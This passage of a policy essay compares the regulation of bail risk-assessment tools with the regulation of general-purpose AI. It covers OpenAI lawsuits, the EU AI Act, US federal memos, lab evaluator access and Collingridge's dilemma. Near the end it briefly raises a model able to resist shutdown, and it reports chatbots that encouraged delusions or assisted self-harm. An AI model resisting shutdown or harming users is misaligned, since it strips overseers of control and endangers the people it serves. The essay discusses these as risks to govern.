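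The lawsuits against OpenAI fit the sequence better. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. No court has ruled on the claims, but they concern harm to users after release, which a developer's earlier tests can easily miss.

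A state can sue a company over how it markets a product without waiting for a new AI law. Defendants who thought a bail score had wronged them had no comparable legal option, because a judge was the one relying on the score.

### What the first rules require

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models, but not to show that the models benefit anyone. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

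Colorado's legislature took the same approach to AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. As passed in 2024, Senate Bill 205 required risk management programs, impact assessments, and notice to the people affected. Legislators later postponed its start date.

This pattern makes sense because a general-purpose model has thousands of purposes and could help a translator while misleading a patient. A bail score has one purpose, so a county can in principle test whether it reduces jailing. For a general-purpose model, any proof of benefit has to come from whoever puts it to a particular use, and OMB's memo places that burden on them, though lightly. US law required proof of safety for medicines from 1938 but proof of effectiveness only from 1962, even though each medicine has one purpose.

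The third expectation is therefore accurate, but almost any first rule would match it. Developers have also given outsiders access without a law requiring it, which is more telling. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) that work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

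No county gave a critic that kind of access to its pretrial office. The arrangement resembles Allegheny County's, where the agency that owned the tool hired its evaluators early. It shares a weakness with PATTERN, whose owner received the reviews and decided what to fix. The evaluators look for dangers rather than benefits, and a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily.

### Alliances that have not formed yet

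So far the fourth expectation has the least support. The bail coalition broke up because members who had promoted risk scores lost faith in them. AI developers are divided, but there has been no such reversal among them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These loose promises resemble the early endorsements of pretrial tools, which groups with different aims could all sign.

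Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The bill has not become law, and by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Both sponsors come from the left, so the bill doesn't show that opponents with different aims have joined forces.

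Proposition 25 united the bail industry, police groups and the ACLU in opposition because it put a specific plan to a single yes-or-no vote. AI policy hasn't yet faced a vote like that. If Congress voted on a licensing system for advanced models, some companies would oppose it as too strict, and some safety groups might oppose it for making dangerous work look official. If together they defeated it, the technology would stay in use. This is a guess based on the alliance in California.

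### Ending a mandate when people have other ways in

Washington has already repealed one set of AI rules. M-25-21 replaced a 2024 Biden administration memo, and government use of AI kept growing. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the new memo kept a significant number of the old safeguards, so agencies had already been working on them since March 2024.

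That differs somewhat from the bail pattern. In Alaska and Utah, legislators repealed laws, but officials kept using the risk assessment tools. The 2024 memo restricted AI use rather than requiring it. Testing the pattern would require a government that made its staff use a chatbot and then dropped the requirement. The dollar deals only made chatbots available.

There is still reason to think employees would keep using AI. Iowa could stop its judges from seeing the PSA because the Department of Corrections supplied the data, but an employee who loses an official chatbot can open another one on a phone. FedScoop cites a 2026 Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization hadn't approved. Cutting off the approved tools could therefore remove the records of AI use without stopping it.

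### Four years or a billion people

Rules reached general-purpose AI in fewer years than they reached risk scores. The EU's powers to enforce its rules on such models began in August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The PSA had been in use for six years, and COMPAS for 18, when California passed the first law requiring repeated tests for bias.

Some rules for federal agencies came before the biggest wave of adoption. The Biden memo preceded the first dollar deal by 16 months. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that agencies' use of generative AI, which produces text or images, had already grown ninefold from 2023 to 2024. According to Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), GSA issued its standard contract clause for buying AI only around the start of October 2026, more than a year after the first deal. Some people who had commented on earlier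 drafts were relieved to have the clause but still worried about how it would work.

Counting people reverses the comparison. About 17% of Americans lived in places that used the PSA by early 2020. If those places booked people into jail at the national rate, they handled about 1.7 million bookings a year. If PSA use grew steadily from zero, it covered roughly 5 million bookings in the six years before California's law. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, more than 200 times the number of bookings.

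| | PSA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First use | July 2013 | November 2022 |
| First law requiring tests, or power to enforce one | 2019, California | August 2026, European Union |
| Delay | 6 years | 3 years 8 months |
| Exposure by then | Perhaps 5 million jail bookings | More than a billion weekly users |

The last row compares unlike things, because a booking can lead to someone losing a job, while most chats have little at stake. Both rules also apply in only some of the places where people use the tools.

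Studies take time however many people use a tool, because researchers have to wait for cases to finish. Dependence grows with the number of users. General-purpose AI therefore had less time than bail scores to produce evidence before the rules arrived, and far more people would notice if the rules took something away.

### Where the comparison fails

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw on the same history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) but conclude that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm, which would leave more time for oversight. They point out that the tools officials use to predict crime or child abuse mostly rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and that almost none use modern AI. The federal record partly supports them. Millions of employees gained access to chatbots within a year, but Veterans Affairs reported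 90 deployed high-impact uses, many in medicine, where testing is routine. The danger is that staff start relying on a chatbot for consequential decisions without anyone deciding that they should.

The first difference from bail is that nobody decides for a billion people that they will ask a chatbot about their symptoms. Counties often adopted risk scores without a public vote, but a judge or court administrator did make the decision, and a later official could reverse it. On the other hand, people choose to use a chatbot and can stop, while Daniel couldn't decline his PSA score.

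A small number of companies build the leading models, so a rule can bind them directly. The European AI Office had to write to only two companies, whereas overseers of bail tools would have had to reach hundreds of counties. But central control helps only if someone uses it, and the Arnold Foundation, which controlled a tool used across the country, could have used its license to require every court to run an outcome evaluation. Developers also lose most of their ability to withdraw a model once they publish it for anyone to download.

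The PSA's points have stayed fixed, so a study of one county remains useful for years, but AI models change several times a year. A study of ChatGPT that began at its launch and took as long as Dane County's trial, about six and a half years, would report in mid-2029 on a model that OpenAI had long since replaced. In its memo, OMB tells agencies to reassess AI after a significant modification, but a vendor can make one at any time. Oversight of AI would have to rely more on frequent measurement, like the monthly count that was missing in Kentucky, than on a single large trial.

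Developers also test their models for dangers before release, more than most suppliers of bail tools did. The break-ins of 2026 happened during such testing, so testing can itself do harm. Northpointe could not have hurt anyone by running COMPAS on old records. It isn't clear that Europe's law covers harm done during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers models still in testing.

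The most serious difference is that some harms from general-purpose AI might leave no chance to correct the mistake. A county that finds its bail scores harmful can drop them, which protects the next defendant even though it doesn't give back the weeks others spent in jail. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, or if people lost control of a model able to resist shutdown, there might be no next time. Adopting AI first and evaluating it later would mean learning about such risks from the disaster itself.

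### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can see which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, so many people and businesses have adapted to it that change is slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control. One of his examples was lead in gasoline, which was hard to remove once refiners and carmakers had designed around it.

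The bail tools fit the first half well. In 2013 the foundation could easily have changed the PSA's terms, but there was almost no evidence of what the tool would do. States were partly responsible for that lack of evidence, since any state that adopted the PSA could have arranged for evaluators first, as Allegheny County did.

The second half fits less well. Stopping the tools once they were in wide use wasn't technically hard, and Iowa did it with one clause in a budget. Counties kept the tools because judges could ignore them, the software cost little, and no one had a better replacement at the same price.

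General-purpose AI may fit the second half better. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, applied much the same reasoning to the dollar deals. In a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop, she argued that agencies should secure good terms during the cheap period because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees and OpenAI's full rate would be $20 a month for each. At half price, the agency would pay $120,000 a year for what used to cost $1, after its staff have spent a year building their work around the tool.

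Her warning has come only partly true. Agencies still got half off from one company, 40% off from another and an extension from a third. A supplier with customers who couldn't leave wouldn't need to offer any of these. Competition between the three companies probably helped, but an agency whose staff have moved their projects into one product will benefit less from it next time.

Collingridge proposed giving up on forecasting and favoring choices that are easy to monitor and reverse. The new contracts meet that standard better than an ordinary subscription does, because an agency that stops using the models stops paying. His advice is less useful where the first mistake might be impossible to recover from, since nobody could learn by correcting it.

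### What early rules can cost

Early rules can also do harm. Adam Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), argues that regulators should generally let people try new technologies and deal with harms as they appear, because rules based on imagined harms block benefits nobody can foresee. OMB's memo applies a similar view to government itself, telling agencies to remove requirements that hold AI back.

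The bail record gives this argument some support. Idaho's abandoned ban on tools not shown to be free of bias might have ruled out all of them. Kentucky's automatic release program spared defendants about 223,000 hours in jail a year. If the state had required a five-year study first, defendants would have spent more than a million additional hours in jail. The delay would also have avoided around 1,800 missed court appearances, but most reformers would reject that tradeoff.

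An early rule can also fail to cover later technology. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI by intended use and had no provisions for models without one. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. If they had passed the first version quickly, Europe would have had an AI law before ChatGPT, but without those duties.

But light rules also have drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that M-25-21 leaves agencies to build their own safeguards, so well-funded agencies will cope and poorer ones may not, including some whose AI most affects low-income people. Counties without research staff had the same trouble with the PSA.

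The drawbacks of a rule depend heavily on its type. A ban stops a use before anyone knows whether it is good. A duty to keep records, such as the one in California's law on AI-drafted police reports, lets the use continue and gives researchers data to study. Such a duty would have been a small burden on courts in 2013, when no one yet knew whether the risk scores worked.
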